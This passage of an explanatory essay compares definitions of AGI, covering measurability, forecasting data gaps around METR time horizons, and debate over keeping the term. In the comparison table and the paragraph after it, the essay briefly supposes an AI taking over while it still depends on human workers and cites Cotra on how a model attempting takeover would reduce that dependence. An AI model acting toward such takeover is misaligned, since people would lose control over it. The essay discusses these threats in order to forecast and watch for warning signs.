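Its standard of comparison would also be less clear. ARC Prize can compare an AI with the median player of a new game. At Maria's hospital, the AI might be compared with an average new buyer, a very good one, or one with ten years' experience at another hospital, who would learn the job much faster.

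Even Chollet's version has a stability problem. ARC Prize openly replaced its first set of puzzles with a harder one, but scores on the two sets aren't comparable. Verdicts can also go out of date quickly. Aguilera Briones concluded that Chollet's definition didn't support claims of AGI, partly because the best competition entry of 2025 had solved only 24% of the second set. Less than a year later, Astra was beating the median human on most levels of the third set.

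A definition that scores low here isn't necessarily useless. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that a forecaster would care more about whether a definition connects to a measurable trend, and that a safety threshold should allow some false alarms in return for early warning.

### How good are the trends?

Performance-based definitions have better data than learning-based ones, but the data has large gaps. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined public records for 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Estimates of training computation exist for 43 of them and METR's time horizons for 26, but only seven systems have both, which leaves seven data points for estimating how much extra computation lengthens the tasks AI can do. Developers of closed models rarely disclose their computing power, and METR had measured none of the open-weight models in the sample.

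Changes to a test can also mislead forecasters. METR revised its time-horizon test, and Costa compared the results for seven systems that had taken both versions. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. If time horizons had doubled five times on the old test, a 32-fold increase, the new test would show about six doublings, or a 65-fold increase. With only seven systems, the true ratio could be anywhere from just over 1 to about 1.4. Even so, a forecaster who joined the two series without adjusting for the difference could get the growth rate wrong.

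METR also produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record, so a flaw in its method could affect most of the evidence. Costa concludes only that a forecast is partly a claim about the tests behind it, not that forecasting is impossible.

There is even less evidence on learning. Most benchmarks for continual learning appeared in 2026, so they are too new to show a long trend. The three versions of ARC-AGI also test rather different things.

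### The definitions side by side

| Definition or threshold | Can people measure it? | Does it track the consequences? | Does it give early warning? | Can the consequences come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like learning | Partly. Tests cover games and short series of tasks, but not months in a job. | Partly. It matters for many jobs, but AI research has sped up without it. | Poorly. It takes six months to confirm six months of learning. | Yes. Hacking and automated research seem to need less of it. |
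| Levels of AGI | Partly. The levels are clear, but nobody has settled which tasks count. | Partly. A high level implies wide usefulness, but a low one can hide a dangerous skill. | Fairly well. A system passes through lower levels on the way. | Yes. A system can be dangerous in one field while weak in others. |
| Economic definitions | Partly. Wages are easy to count, but people can argue about what replaces a worker. | Well for jobs, but poorly for loss of control. | Poorly. The evidence builds up as jobs are already changing. | Yes. Companies may automate AI research before most other work. |
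| Automated AI research | Partly. Companies can estimate the speed-up, but they keep much of the evidence private. | Well. Faster research could bring most other consequences forward. | Fairly well. The speed-up starts before full automation, though the last stage may be short. | Some can. Hacking and help with weapons don't depend on it. |
| Single dangerous capabilities | Fairly well. Direct tests exist, but models outgrow them. | Well for the danger in question, but not for jobs. | Well, if developers set the threshold below the dangerous level. | Yes, if the danger is one that nobody tests for. |
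| Self-sufficient AI | Poorly. People can only estimate how much of the supply chain still needs them. | Well for extinction, but less well for jobs. | Poorly. AI would already run much of industry. | Mostly. AI could take over while it still needed human workers. |

Some of these entries are debatable. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy before it transforms research would rate the economic definitions higher for early warning. Cotra's milestone also gives more warning than its entry suggests if people watch for steps towards it. She suggests asking what a model that tried to take over this summer would do to become less dependent on people, then looking for signs of that.

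### Should people keep the word?

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares defining AGI to giving a driver a destination, which needs to be more precise the closer she gets. "London" is enough when she sets out from Edinburgh, but she will need a street name by the time she reaches the suburbs.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, makes a similar argument and would drop the term. She describes AGI in *The term AGI is almost useless* as a fuzzy cloud of related ideas. When AI could only filter spam or read postcodes, the cloud was so far away that everyone was pointing in roughly the same direction. Today's models are inside it, since they meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'.

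Toner would rather people name the change they have in mind. Her examples are fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as humans, self-sufficient AI, and AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration. For AI far beyond today's, she suggests "superintelligence", which is also vague but useful because such AI is still far enough away. One reader replied that people were already giving that word misleading definitions too.

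People who care about learning would lose little by following this advice, because Toner's list already includes adaptability, which she connects with massive job losses. They could forecast adaptability under its own name, and a model's skill with spreadsheets would not be enough to show that it had arrived.

One argument for keeping the term "AGI" is that it had a reasonable meaning before companies stretched it. Marcus argues in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant flexible competence, including the ability to adapt to new situations, and that claims to have reached it depend on redefining it. If so, giving up the term would reward the people who blurred its meaning. But the original meaning may not have been very precise. Aguilera Briones cites a survey from about two decades ago that collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence.

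The term AGI has also had legal and financial consequences. Under the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, independent experts would have to verify a declaration of AGI. Fletcher and Khan warn that such a clause can reward delay and ambiguity. Elon Musk argued in his lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI. These cases are exceptions to the claim in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* that a company's declaration of AGI is "not an actionable event". But they are weak reasons to keep the term, since future contracts could use a profit figure or a specific capability instead.
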